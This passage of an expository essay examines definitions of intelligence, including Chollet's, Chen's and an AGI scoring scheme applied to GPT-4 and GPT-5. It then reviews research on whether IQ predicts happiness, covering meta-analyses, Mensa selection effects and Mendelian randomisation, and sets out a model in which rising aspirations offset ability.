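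Chollet keeps the psychometric idea of giving many different tasks that the test-taker hasn't seen before, and adds the requirement that the test-taker's developers haven't seen them either. He drops the psychologists' exact list of abilities, and leaves out acquired ones such as reading. He also keeps the optimisation approach's idea of a formal score that could apply to machines, but gives up on a universal scale, and so rejects both Legg and Hutter's measure and universal psychometrics.

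Chollet's reason is that human intelligence is quite specialised. He compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so fitness tests would also produce a general factor. Yet the fittest person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a rule that goes to the farthest point each time. Chollet concludes that we have to choose which tasks matter, and he chooses the ones that matter to humans.

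Chollet's formula deals well with some of the five cases. Money doesn't appear in it, so the heir's inheritance doesn't raise the heir's score. Natural selection gets a very low score because it needed so much experience. The boy who wants to go home is still a problem, since Chollet assumes that the learner is trying to do well and says he won't attempt to model why. The woman with the garden is also still a problem, because her wishes don't affect which tasks count.

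Chen objects that this definition would make people less intelligent as they grew up, because children learn better than adults. Whether they do depends on the task. A small child may pick up a language more easily than her mother, but probably not tax law. Chen also describes two students, one who learns faster up to 90 percent of the material and another who learns faster after that. Chollet's formula can rank them only after someone decides how much skill is enough. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker takes a position that seems about right, doubting that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning but finding it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it.

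If Chollet is right, premise 1 of the argument about happiness needs rewording, because intelligence would be the ability to learn, from little information, how to reach goals. A clever man who had never had a chance to learn about marriage would start with no particular advantage at it.

### Scoring machines on human abilities

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers argued for years about "general intelligence" in machines with little reference to research on human tests. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) started from that research instead. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the best-known version of the hierarchy with *g* at the top, and made each worth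 10 points. They scored two of OpenAI's models as follows.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
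| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Companies have since released stronger models, so the method matters more here than the totals. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the psychologists' abilities and adapt their tests, but they score each test-taker against a fixed standard of 100 points instead of ranking it within a population. They also make no claim about outcomes, because the score leaves out physical skills and isn't meant to predict which jobs AI will take over. The abilities include planning, but somebody else supplies the goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could perhaps score 100 without ever pursuing anything of its own accord.

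Critics have mostly objected to adding the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 percent for speed and nothing for storing memories would get 9 points from the two together, and doubts that something unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide severe deficits. Multiplying the ten scores would give GPT-5 zero, which would be too strict, since people with severe amnesia can have a normal IQ. The right way to combine the scores depends on how far one ability can make up for another, which may well differ between people and machines.

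*g* is a fact about how people differ from each other. Suppose we gave tests of arithmetic and vocabulary to a hundred pocket calculators and a hundred electronic dictionaries. The calculators would get full marks for arithmetic and none for vocabulary, and the dictionaries would do the reverse. The correlation between the two tests would be −1, even if they were excellent tests with a strong positive correlation among people. A machine need not have whatever makes human abilities go together, whether that is a shared resource, overlapping processes or a childhood in which each skill helps the others develop.

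Language models seem to have a general factor, perhaps because companies build them in similar ways. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use, and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, also found a strong general factor, but warned that their tests may have been too alike. They add that models don't get tired, so researchers can measure each skill reliably with hundreds of questions, which also raises the correlations. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found lower correlations, averaging 0.56, and three factors instead of one.

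Even if there is a single factor, it may not be the same thing as *g* in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the largest of those three factors, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the size of the model (on a logarithmic scale). A model may be good at everything simply because a company spent more on it, in which case its success, like the heir's, comes from money.

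A test item may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY could solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the programmer has solved the puzzles and the program only records the solution. A high score is good evidence about a person because we know roughly how people get high scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that showing a test works for humans can't settle whether it works for machines.

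### Predicting and benefiting

Chen wants a single definition that would let us compare people and AI fairly. Chen judges six existing definitions by Carnap's four requirements, finds fault with all of them, and proposes that intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

Chen argues that prediction alone is not enough for intelligence, because two people may both expect rain and only one of them take an umbrella. Weather forecasting systems predict well, but few people call them intelligent. To benefit from a prediction, an agent has to think of possible actions and judge which would have the best result. In another example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One cuts down on olive oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses at a reasonable price, rents them out when demand is high and makes a fortune. Chen counts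 the second as more intelligent.

The proposal handles natural selection better than the optimisation definition does. Natural selection doesn't predict anything, so it isn't intelligent, and neither are viruses, however adaptable they are. This agrees with how most people use the word "intelligent".

This definition does less well on the other cases. The person who reserved the presses needed money to do it, and someone poorer with the same idea could not have made the same fortune. The heir can accurately predict that a large enough cheque will get him the house, and benefit from being right. The paralysed mathematician may predict better than anyone and benefit very little.

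Chen would test everyone in the same simulated world, with the same information and physical abilities. This stops wealth and paralysis from affecting the results, but it does so by adding Yudkowsky's proviso about hands. The definition itself still refers to how much a person benefits.

The woman with the garden is difficult for a different reason. Chen lets each person's own values decide what counts as a benefit, so that someone who makes sacrifices for her family can still be acting intelligently. By that standard the woman has benefited as much as she could wish, so we again have to compare her contentment with somebody else's fortune, and the two have no common unit. Chen suggests that it is easy to give everyone the same target in a simulated world. That is true of programs, but Chen also remarks that a person playing a puzzle game may give up points to enjoy it more, and the boy who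 wants to go home would also give up points in a simulation.

Chen says that we can't yet score today's AI systems, because they lack either the ability to predict without being prompted or the ability to benefit. Yet one test Chen suggests is to ask a laundry robot when to hang out the washing and then check how wet the clothes are. An AI system could take that test now, even if it had nothing to gain from dry clothes.

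## What studies find about intelligence and happiness

Step 6 of the argument about happiness is that people with high IQ scores are not clearly happier than people with low ones. This is a claim about how people's lives go, so no definition of intelligence can settle it. Psychologists have been testing it since at least 1915, when one had English schoolboys rate each other's cheerfulness.

### Studies of individuals

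Veenhoven and Choi (2012), in *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?*, reviewed 23 studies covering 15,827 people in ten countries. They defined happiness as enjoyment of one's life as a whole, and counted test scores and school grades as measures of intelligence. They could not calculate an average correlation because the studies differed too much, so they described the pattern across the 61 separate results.

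Most of the results showed almost no link between intelligence and happiness. In one study, 550 Scots born in 1921 took an intelligence test at age 11 and rated their satisfaction with life at 79, and the correlation was 0.00. In a forty-year follow-up of gifted American children, those with IQs above 180 were no happier than those with IQs above 140. The clearest negative result came from 422 managers at an American telephone company. Those with higher scores seemed to take less pleasure in life, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.34, but the pleasure ratings came from experts rather than from the managers themselves.

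In one Dutch study of 1,893 people, those who scored higher on a test of verbal ability at 12 rated their lives more highly at 53. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Findings on Happiness and Intelligence*, the estimated effect fell by about four fifths and was no longer statistically significant once researchers adjusted for family background and the person's own social status. Family background could explain both a child's verbal ability and her later happiness. But her own status may result from her ability, in which case adjusting for it removes part of the ability's effect on happiness.

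"No correlation" is a slightly stronger conclusion than these studies support. Veenhoven and Choi mostly went by whether each result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A study needs about 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05, and the studies they reviewed averaged fewer than 700. Many of those studies could have missed a correlation that small. Together they are much better evidence against a correlation of 0.3, which even a study of 100 people would usually detect.

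Researchers do find a strong correlation between intelligence and happiness if they ask people how intelligent they are instead of testing them. This is probably because happy people think well of themselves.

*Smarter people are happier, says new analysis involving 80,000 participants* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a meta-analysis by Erik Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues. For life satisfaction, they combined 33 papers with nearly 50,000 participants. The average correlation with intelligence was positive, but weak and not statistically significant. With so many people, even a correlation of 0.02 would normally be significant, so either the average was practically zero or the results varied a good deal between studies.

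Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues combined 38 studies with nearly 30,000 participants and found a modest but statistically significant positive correlation between intelligence and job satisfaction. Clever people tend to earn more and to have more complex jobs, with more variety and independence, and people in such jobs are more satisfied. When the researchers held income and job complexity constant, cleverer people were less satisfied with their jobs.

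An invented example shows how a link can change sign like this. Suppose that ability correlates with job complexity at 0.5, and complexity with job satisfaction at 0.3. If ability affected satisfaction only by getting people complex jobs, the two would correlate at 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. If they correlate at only 0.10, something else about able people must be making them less satisfied.

Jarrett suggests boredom, which is plausible if the job is too easy. But very able women rarely have simple jobs, and whatever kept one of them out of a harder job, such as illness or a sick parent, may make her unhappy. Holding jobs constant also leaves out the benefit of getting a better one.

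### One American survey with two answers

Two analyses of the General Social Survey seem to contradict each other. Both use its three-answer question about happiness and its ten-word vocabulary test, which has a correlation of 0.71 with general intelligence according to Discover's *Verbal intelligence by demographic*. In Experimental History, Mastroianni reports that among 30,346 people, those who knew more words were slightly less happy (a correlation of −0.06). In *Relative Verbal Intelligence and Happiness*, Nikolaev and McGee (2016) analysed up to 25,257 people from the same survey and found that those who knew more words were slightly happier.

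Nikolaev and McGee's effect is small too. Each extra word a person knew multiplied the odds of a happier answer by about 1.03. If 30 percent of people who knew four words said they were very happy, about 33 percent of people who knew eight would. This is roughly a correlation of 0.03 or 0.04.

Nikolaev and McGee adjusted for age, sex and race, and in some calculations for marriage, work, religion, and parents' education and income. Mastroianni doesn't mention adjusting for anything. That probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Black respondents reported less happiness and tend to score lower on such tests, so leaving race out should make the correlation more positive. Mastroianni also had about ten more years of data, which added some 5,000 people. The correlation among those people would have to be around −0.5 to lower the overall figure to −0.06, and nothing else in this literature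 is close to that.

A much simpler explanation is that Mastroianni may not have reversed the survey's happiness scale. The survey stores "very happy" as 1, "pretty happy" as 2 and "not too happy" as 3, so a higher number means a less happy person. Nikolaev and McGee reversed this order, but Mastroianni doesn't say whether he did. If he didn't, his −0.06 means that people with larger vocabularies were slightly happier, and the two analyses roughly agree. This is a guess, but a 1981 study of 2,650 American adults, included in Veenhoven and Choi's review, also used a short verbal test and found a correlation of +0.06.

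Nikolaev and McGee were more interested in how people compare with their peers, so they measured how far each person's vocabulary score was above or below the average for people of the same sex and age group in the same state. They estimate that more than 40 percent of the most verbally able people in a group are very happy, compared with 24 percent of the least able.

That gap is striking, but if it runs from the lowest possible standing to the highest, it applies to few people, because most are near the middle. The same estimate implies a difference of only about 5 percentage points between someone one standard deviation below her peers' average and someone one standard deviation above it.

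These data also make it hard to separate the effects of relative and absolute ability on happiness. Group averages vary much less than individual scores within groups, so a person's score closely tracks her distance from her group's average. The standard deviations of these two measures, 2.14 and 2.03, imply a correlation of about 0.95. A person with a large vocabulary is nearly always above her peers' average as well.

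The distinction would matter if we wanted to make people happier. If people enjoy being cleverer than their neighbours, one person's gain in happiness is another's loss, and making everybody cleverer would not make people happier overall.

### Comparing countries

Veenhoven and Choi compared 143 countries and reached the opposite conclusion. Average IQ and average happiness correlated at 0.60. They suggest that an intelligent population can run a modern society with good health care and a working government, which benefits everyone in it, including people with low IQs. A clever person would be no happier than her compatriots, but all of them would be happier than people in countries with a lower average IQ.

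The correlation depends heavily on which countries one compares.

| Countries | Correlation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 143 |
| Poor | 0.52 | 75 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 65 |
| Asian | 0.62 | 20 |
| Latin American | 0.47 | 24 |
| Western | 0.43 | 23 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.20 | 15 |
| African | 0.06 | 35 |
| East European | 0.02 | 25 |

Much of the overall correlation comes from a group of poor, mostly African countries with low scores and low happiness. When Veenhoven and Choi held average buying power constant, the correlation fell to 0.35, and when they also allowed for the rule of law and the effectiveness of government, it fell to 0.27. They read this as support for their explanation, in which intelligence makes a country happy by bringing wealth and good government. But the correlation would also fall if wealth made people both happier and better at tests, by paying for food, medicine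 and schools.

The IQ data are a worse problem. They come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who had test results for only 113 of their 192 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring ones. Their lowest national average is 59, which would put the typical adult in that country in the range where psychologists diagnose intellectual disability. That isn't credible, and it is far more likely that the samples were poor or the test didn't suit the people who took it.

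Even with perfect data, a correlation between countries would be weak evidence about individuals. Countries with more doctors may be healthier, but this doesn't mean that doctors are healthier than their patients. The argument about happiness concerns how a person's ability affects their own happiness, so the national figures are only indirectly relevant.

### Whether the questions work alike for everyone

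These comparisons all assume that a clever person and a less clever one who feel equally good will answer a question about happiness in the same way. Psychologists call this property of a questionnaire measurement invariance. Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko tested for it in two American surveys, one of 8,474 people and the other of 6,472, in *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels* (2025).

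The researchers had set out to answer a different question, whether very high intelligence is bad for people. At first it seemed to be, because depression scores fell as IQ rose to about 132 for men and 126 for women, but rose slightly at higher IQs. The researchers then checked the questionnaires.

The check uses the same kind of model as Spearman's, with distress in place of *g*:

answer = baseline + (loading × distress) + specific part

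The baseline is the answer that a person with average distress tends to give. The loading is how strongly the answer depends on distress. Scores are comparable only if both are the same at every level of intelligence.

Suppose two people are equally distressed, one standard deviation above average, and rate how often they feel "downhearted" on a scale from 1 to 4. Both have a baseline of 1.7. If the loading is 0.6 for the person with the lower IQ and 0.4 for the one with the higher IQ, their expected answers are 2.3 and 2.1. A researcher would conclude that the cleverer person was less distressed. For two people one standard deviation below average, the expected answers are 1.1 and 1.3, so the cleverer one seems more distressed. If the baselines differ as well, the error could be in either direction and of any size.

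Czerwiński and colleagues found that loadings tended to fall as intelligence rose for most of the seven questions about depression and for three of the five questions in the other survey, including how often people had been "a happy person". They withdrew the finding about very high intelligence because the questionnaires might have caused the bend in the curve.

They don't know why the loadings fall. Clever people may interpret the questions or think about them differently, since answering a questionnaire partly tests comprehension. Their distress may also take a different form, which would make the usual signs less informative.

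The finding concerns two short questionnaires, and its estimates at the extremes of intelligence are based on the equivalent of fewer than 90 people of each sex. But it is a problem for the whole literature, because hardly anyone has checked the other scales. Nobody can run this check on a survey with only one question about happiness, such as the General Social Survey, because the method compares several answers. A correlation of 0.04 or −0.04 could therefore easily be due to how people answer questions, though the problem doesn't show that clever people are much happier or more miserable than they report.

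### Why Mensa misleads

Some of the best-known evidence that very clever people are unhappy comes from Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 percent on an intelligence test. *Is intelligence related to happiness?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2017 study in which Edith Pollet and Tatjana Schnell compared Mensa members with people who had doctorates and ordinary adults. The Mensa members were substantially less happy than both groups and found less meaning in life.

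Mensa members are not typical of the people who could join, because they chose to take a test and become members. Someone who already has interesting work and congenial friends has less reason to join. Suppose a million people in a country qualify, and a fifth of them are unhappy. If 2 percent of the unhappy people join and 1 percent of the others do, Mensa will have 4,000 unhappy members and 8,000 others. A third of its members will be unhappy, even if high intelligence made none of them unhappy.

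The people with doctorates are not typical either. They had all finished a long and difficult project, so the group excluded anyone whom depression had forced to give up. The study therefore compared people who had passed a test with people who had completed such a project. Pollet and Schnell suggest that intellectual potential makes people happy only when they use it. That may be right, but the groups could also differ because of how people got into them.

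In 2011 Linda Wirthwein and Detlef Rost compared gifted and average adults from a long-term German research project rather than from a club. Dolan reports that they found no notable difference in life satisfaction or in pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The gifted adults were a little less satisfied with their leisure time, perhaps because they worked longer hours.

Studies of gifted children have a problem similar to the Mensa one. Czerwiński and colleagues cite research in which adolescents formally identified as gifted had worse mental health than gifted peers without the label. The label itself may be a burden, or parents and teachers may be more likely to have a child tested when she is already bored or in trouble.

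### The lowest scorers

The evidence of a difference is better at the low end of the scale. Ali, Ambler and colleagues analysed a survey of 6,870 people aged 16 or over in private households in England in *The relationship between happiness and intelligent quotient* (2013). They estimated verbal IQ from a reading test and asked a question about happiness with three possible answers. According to Dolan, people in the lowest IQ range were the least happy. Experimental History, apparently describing the same study, calls them "a little less happy than everyone else".

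The lowest scorers also had lower incomes and poorer health, and were more likely to need help with everyday activities. These differences explained much of the gap. Dolan concludes that their unhappiness was not a direct result of their intelligence. This is true, but premise 4 of the argument says only that ability makes a difference to happiness, and that difference can be indirect. A man who can't follow the instructions for his medicine or fill in a job application may end up ill and poor as a result. But a long illness could also lower his test score, income and happiness, in which case ability would not be the cause. Surveying people once can't distinguish between these explanations.

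Magnus Nordmo and colleagues (2025) studied more than 270,000 Norwegian men who had been tested for military service in late adolescence, and followed their medical records into their late thirties. As Dolan reports, men with higher scores were less likely to be diagnosed with each of the mental disorders studied, except bipolar disorder. The risk of a diagnosis was especially high for men with both low scores and little education.

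This study doesn't depend on a questionnaire about feelings, so it partly avoids the problem that Czerwiński and colleagues found. But doctors can diagnose only the people who come to see them, and may find disorders harder to recognise in very clever patients. The men's families may also have influenced both their scores and their later health. A man without a disorder isn't necessarily happy, but depression and anxiety make people miserable, so it would be surprising if a group with higher rates of them were as happy as everyone else.

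In another long-term study, described by Dolan, Satoshi Kanazawa found that Britons with higher childhood intelligence had steadier life satisfaction in their thirties, forties and early fifties. Money, health and marriage did not fully explain this. If two groups are equally satisfied on average, the steadier one must have fewer very good years as well as fewer very bad ones. Comparing only their averages would show no difference, though many people would prefer the steadier life.

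A few studies point the other way. Veenhoven and Choi conclude that people with intellectual disabilities are happier than others, but they rely on two comparisons. In one, parents rated how cheerful 80 American children were. The other, of 376 adults, found a very small difference that was not statistically significant. People with intellectual disabilities may also live in more sheltered conditions than low scorers who have to manage alone. These results don't outweigh the English and Norwegian ones, but they are a reason to doubt that a low score makes people unhappy wherever they live.

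People with the lowest intelligence scores can be less happy than others even when the overall correlation between intelligence and happiness is very weak. If the lowest-scoring tenth were less happy than everyone else by 0.3 of a standard deviation, and intelligence made no difference among the other nine tenths, the correlation across the whole population would be only about 0.05. Someone who saw that figure might conclude that intelligence hardly matters to anyone's happiness, when in this example it matters noticeably to one person in ten.

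### Looking for causes in genes

None of the studies so far can show that intelligence causes a difference in happiness, because nobody can randomly give some people more intelligence. Mendelian randomisation is an attempt to use genetic inheritance as a substitute. Parents pass on a random half of their genes to each child, so some people inherit more of the variants associated with high test scores. If intelligence makes people happier, people with more of those variants should be a little happier.

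In *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing*, Armitage, Wootton and colleagues (2024) started with genetic variants that earlier researchers had linked to intelligence in 269,867 people. They then checked, mostly in other people, whether the same variants were associated with wellbeing, which combined life satisfaction, pleasant feelings, and low levels of depression and neuroticism. For each variant, they divided its effect on wellbeing by its effect on intelligence. For example, if a variant raised test scores by 0.02 standard deviations and wellbeing by 0.001, the estimated effect of intelligence on wellbeing would be 0.001 ÷ 0.02, or 0.05. They then combined the estimates from 126 variants.

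The result was −0.004, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.028 to 0.017. Taken at face value, this interval means that an extra 15 IQ points would change a person's wellbeing by less than 0.03 of a standard deviation in either direction.

When Armitage and colleagues held years of schooling constant, the effect of intelligence became negative, at −0.044. Schooling had a positive effect of 0.103 when they held intelligence constant. Clever people tend to stay at school longer, so holding schooling constant, like holding jobs constant, leaves out part of what intelligence may do for people. The researchers suggest that clever people who leave school early may suffer because others see them as underachievers, or that clever people may worry more.

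They also found signs of an effect in the opposite direction. An increase of one standard deviation in wellbeing raised intelligence by an estimated 0.199, though the confidence interval runs from 0.014 to 0.390. If this is right, part of any correlation between intelligence and happiness comes from happy people doing better on tests.

The method works only if the variants affect wellbeing solely through intelligence. A variant that helps the brain develop might also protect against depression, which would make intelligence look more beneficial than it is. Parents may also bias the result, because a child who inherits favourable variants usually has a parent who carries them too and who may provide a richer and calmer home. Comparing siblings would deal with this, but Armitage and colleagues didn't have enough data on families. Once schooling was held constant, the variants were also too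 weakly related to intelligence to meet the usual standard for this kind of analysis, so the figure of −0.044 is less reliable than the overall result.

Even the overall result describes only an average straight-line trend, so it could be close to zero while the lowest scorers were considerably worse off. This is particularly so as many participants came from UK Biobank, a research project whose volunteers are better educated than the general population.

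Armitage and colleagues also followed British children born in 1991 and 1992, comparing 3,179 people's IQs at age 8 with their wellbeing at 26. An extra 15 IQ points went with about 0.07 of a standard deviation more life satisfaction, but about 0.03 less happiness. Reaching one's goals should matter more for life satisfaction than for happiness, so the direction of the difference fits the optimisation definition, but the difference is tiny. Two thirds of the participants had university degrees, so this group too included few of the people who seem to be worst off.

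These studies are consistent with a small average benefit, but not a large one. They therefore don't undermine step 6 for most of the population. People with the lowest scores do seem to be less happy than others, but nobody has yet shown how much of this difference is due to ability itself.

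## How the choice of goals hides the effect of ability

Clever people could be much better than others at reaching goals and still be no more satisfied, because they might also set harder goals. The student who aimed at 90 marks and fell short and Ben with his 7 bits were both examples. If such cases are typical, someone who accepts the optimisation definition can explain why researchers find such a weak link between IQ and happiness, without denying that people want to be happy or that IQ tests measure intelligence.

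A few examples show only that the choice of goals can hide the effect of ability. To explain a weak correlation across a whole population, aspirations would have to rise with ability by about a particular amount, which we can calculate with a simple model.

### A model of the aspiration gap

Let *q* be a person's ability in standard units, so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose that:

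achievement = 0.5*q* + *e*

aspiration = *gq* + *u*

satisfaction = achievement − aspiration

Here *e* covers everything besides ability that affects what a person achieves, such as health and luck, and *u* covers everything besides ability that affects how high she aims, such as her parents' hopes for her. Both average zero, have a variance of 0.75, and are unrelated to ability and to each other. The number *g* is how much aspiration rises with each extra unit of ability. Satisfaction is the aspiration gap with its sign reversed.

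The variance of achievement is 0.5² + 0.75 = 1, so the correlation between ability and achievement is 0.5. This is a strong effect, near the top of the range researchers have estimated for job performance.

Putting the first two equations into the third gives:

satisfaction = (0.5 − *g*)*q* + *e* − *u*

The effect of ability now depends only on the difference between what it adds to achievement and what it adds to aspiration. If *g* is 0.5, the difference is zero and ability has no effect.

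The correlation is the covariance of ability and satisfaction (the average product of their distances from their means) divided by their two standard deviations. The covariance is 0.5 − *g*, because *e* and *u* are unrelated to ability. Ability has a standard deviation of 1, and satisfaction has a variance of (0.5 − *g*)² + 0.75 + 0.75. So:

*r* = (0.5 − *g*) ÷ √((0.5 − *g*)² + 1.5)

When *g* is 0.4, for example, this is 0.1 ÷ √1.51, or about 0.08.

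| Where goals come from | Correlation between ability and satisfaction |
|---|---|
| People choose them, *g* = 0.25 | 0.20 |
| People choose them, *g* = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| People choose them, *g* = 0.5 | 0 |
| People choose them, *g* = 0.6 | −0.08 |
| Everyone has the same goal | 0.50 |
| Someone assigns goals at random | 0.36 |

Ability raises achievement by the same amount in every row. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and we pick two people at random, again assuming bell curves. The more able person will have achieved more about 67 times in 100, but will be more satisfied only 50 times in 100. When *g* is 0.6, more able people still achieve more but are slightly less satisfied than others.

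If everyone has the same goal, satisfaction is achievement minus a fixed number, so it correlates with ability exactly as strongly as achievement does. For the last row, I in effect shuffled the goals that people chose when *g* was 0.4. Those goals had a variance of 0.4² + 0.75 = 0.91, so satisfaction has a variance of 1 + 0.91, and its correlation with ability is 0.5 ÷ √1.91, or 0.36. This is lower than 0.5 because some able people get impossible goals and some less able people get easy ones.

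### Would the two effects really cancel?

One objection is that this explanation needs a coincidence. To keep the correlation between −0.05 and 0.05, *g* has to be between about 0.44 and 0.56. If *g* were 0.25, the correlation would be 0.20, and researchers would have noticed. It would be strange if ability raised aspirations by the required amount among Scottish pensioners, Dutch adults and Americans.

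It would be much less strange if people aimed at what they thought they could get. In the model, the best forecast of a person's achievement from her ability alone is 0.5*q*. If she takes that forecast as her goal, *g* is exactly 0.5. In general, whether people do better or worse than a good forecast doesn't depend on their ability. If able people regularly did better than they had forecast, they could improve their forecasts by raising them, and they would keep raising them until the pattern disappeared.

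But people can have goals they don't expect to reach. *When Aspirations Exceed Expectations*, a paper on depression among students, distinguishes the level of education people expect to reach from the level they would choose under ideal conditions. A student can want to be a surgeon but expect to become a nurse, and ability may affect what students want much less than what they expect.

People also misjudge their own ability. If they recognised only half of the difference that ability makes, *g* would be 0.25 and able people would often do better than they expected. School marks, job applications and promotions should probably correct such mistakes over time. If so, the two effects should cancel more completely in middle age than at 17.

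### A mediator with an opposing effect

Ability affects which goals people choose in the model, and those goals affect how satisfied they are. This makes the choice of goals what statisticians call a mediator. A confounder, by contrast, is a common cause of two things that makes the relation between them misleading, as family background may be for test scores and happiness. In the model, ability affects satisfaction by two paths, a positive one through achievement and a negative one through aspiration.

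In the model, a correlation of zero is a good guide to what would happen if someone became abler, though it would be a bad one if a confounder were responsible. When *g* is 0.5, a woman who became abler would achieve more and want more, and on average would be no more satisfied. The survey therefore correctly shows whether being cleverer would make her happier, and it misleads only people who want to know whether able people are better at reaching a given goal.

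A researcher could find that out by comparing people who have the same aspirations. This works in the model: among people with the same aspiration, each extra unit of ability adds 0.5 to satisfaction, the same amount it adds to achievement. But the method can fail if ambition affects effort as well as satisfaction.

Suppose first that aiming high makes people work harder:

achievement = 0.3*q* + 0.4 × aspiration + *e*

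As before, aspiration is 0.5*q* plus a part unrelated to ability. An extra unit of ability therefore raises achievement by 0.5 in total, 0.3 directly and 0.2 through higher aspiration.

Now suppose instead that people differ in drive, *d*, which is unrelated to ability. Drive makes them aim higher and also work harder, but the aim itself has no effect on how hard they work:

aspiration = 0.5*q* + *d*

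achievement = 0.5*q* + 0.4*d* + *e*

Since *d* is aspiration minus 0.5*q*, we can rewrite the last equation as 0.3*q* + 0.4 × aspiration + *e*, which is the first equation. A survey would therefore produce the same data either way, and a researcher who held aspiration constant would estimate the effect of ability as 0.3.

If she could give everyone the same goal, an extra unit of ability would add 0.3 to achievement in the case where goals cause effort, and 0.5 in the case where drive causes both goals and effort. Holding aspiration constant gives the wrong answer in the second case because a less able person who aims as high as a more able one usually has more drive, which makes up some of the difference in what they achieve. A bigger survey of the same kind would have the same problem.

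### From James to Michalos

The idea that satisfaction depends on the gap between what people aim for and what they achieve is much older than the dispute about intelligence. In 1890 the American psychologist William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* that a person's self-esteem equals her success divided by her pretensions, meaning what she sets out to be or do. He pointed out that she can raise her self-esteem by reducing her pretensions as well as by succeeding more, and thought that giving up a pretension could be as great a relief as fulfilling it.

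James used this to explain why the second-best boxer in the world may be ashamed, while a weak man whom anyone could beat doesn't mind because he gave up fighting long ago. James would have been mortified if others knew much more psychology than he did, but he was happy to know no Greek.

James divided where the model above subtracts, but this makes little difference, because taking logarithms turns his fraction into a subtraction. It matters more that he was writing about self-esteem, since a person can think well of herself while being unhappy about her marriage or her health.

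The Canadian philosopher Alex Michalos developed the idea into multiple discrepancies theory, which he published in 1985. He argued that people's satisfaction depends on seven gaps, between what they have now and:

- what they want
- what relevant other people have
- the best they have had in the past
- what they expected, three years ago, to have by now
- what they expect to have in five years
- what they deserve
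- what they need.

According to the theory, the other gaps affect satisfaction partly by changing the first. For example, a man who learns that his colleagues earn more than he does may start to want a higher salary.

Michalos tested the theory on nearly 700 undergraduates at the University of Guelph in Ontario. The seven gaps together explained 53 percent of the variance in the students' satisfaction with life and 49 percent in their happiness. Among 450 older people in Ontario, the gaps explained about a third of the variance in satisfaction and about a quarter in happiness.

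These shares are much larger than any that researchers have found for IQ, but they probably exaggerate how much the gaps matter. The students reported both the gaps and their satisfaction, and someone in a good mood may well judge that she has most of what she wants. The wording of a question can make this worse. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* gives a question from a later survey by Michalos and a colleague in British Columbia, "How satisfied are you with the gap between what you have and want". The answers are bound to correlate with life satisfaction, because they are themselves ratings of satisfaction.

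The theory also makes it harder to predict the effect of ability. A clever woman may want more than other people do, but she may also have more than her neighbours and more than she expected three years ago. The model includes only the gap between what she has and what she wants, so it leaves out these other comparisons, which could work in her favour.

### Do higher goals lower satisfaction?

Experiments on goal-setting avoid some of these problems because the researchers know what people are aiming at and how well they do. In studies published in 1992, Anthony Mento, Edwin Locke and Howard Klein found that people with higher goals expected to be less satisfied with any given level of performance. A student who hopes for an A, for example, expects to be unhappy with a B, which would delight a student who hopes for a C.

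This supports the third equation of the model, but people were predicting their feelings about a single performance. They may get over a disappointing grade faster than they expect, and one grade is a small part of their lives.

Other experiments support the idea that ambition drives effort. In 2002, Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that specific, difficult goals lead to better performance than easy goals or being told to "do your best". This holds as long as people are committed to the goal, have the ability to reach it and get feedback on their progress. Difficult goals make them try harder and persist longer. According to Locke and Latham, people with high goals achieve more because they are not satisfied with less.

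Experimenters assigned many of these goals, so the results can't all be due to some people having more drive. Aiming high does seem to raise achievement, so raising one's aspiration by one unit widens the gap by less than one unit. If the extra effort adds 0.4 units of achievement, as in the earlier example, the gap grows by 0.6.

### Do aspirations rise with ability?

The explanation also works only if abler people aim higher, and there is reasonable evidence that they do. In the 1960s William Sewell and his colleagues followed high-school students in Wisconsin into adulthood. They concluded that able students got better marks, that good marks brought encouragement from parents and teachers, and that this encouragement led students to plan for more education and better jobs.

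Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller (2012) studied 717 gifted Americans whose lives researchers had followed for seven decades. Even in this group, those with higher mental ability were more ambitious. The more ambitious people got more education, more prestigious jobs and higher incomes, but were only slightly more satisfied with their lives.

This is roughly what the model predicts, but neither study provides a value for *g*. To estimate *g*, researchers would have to measure aspiration and achievement on the same scale and check whether ability raises both by the same amount. They could do this for years of education or income, but it is much harder for goals such as having a happy family.

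### Income and people who are good with numbers

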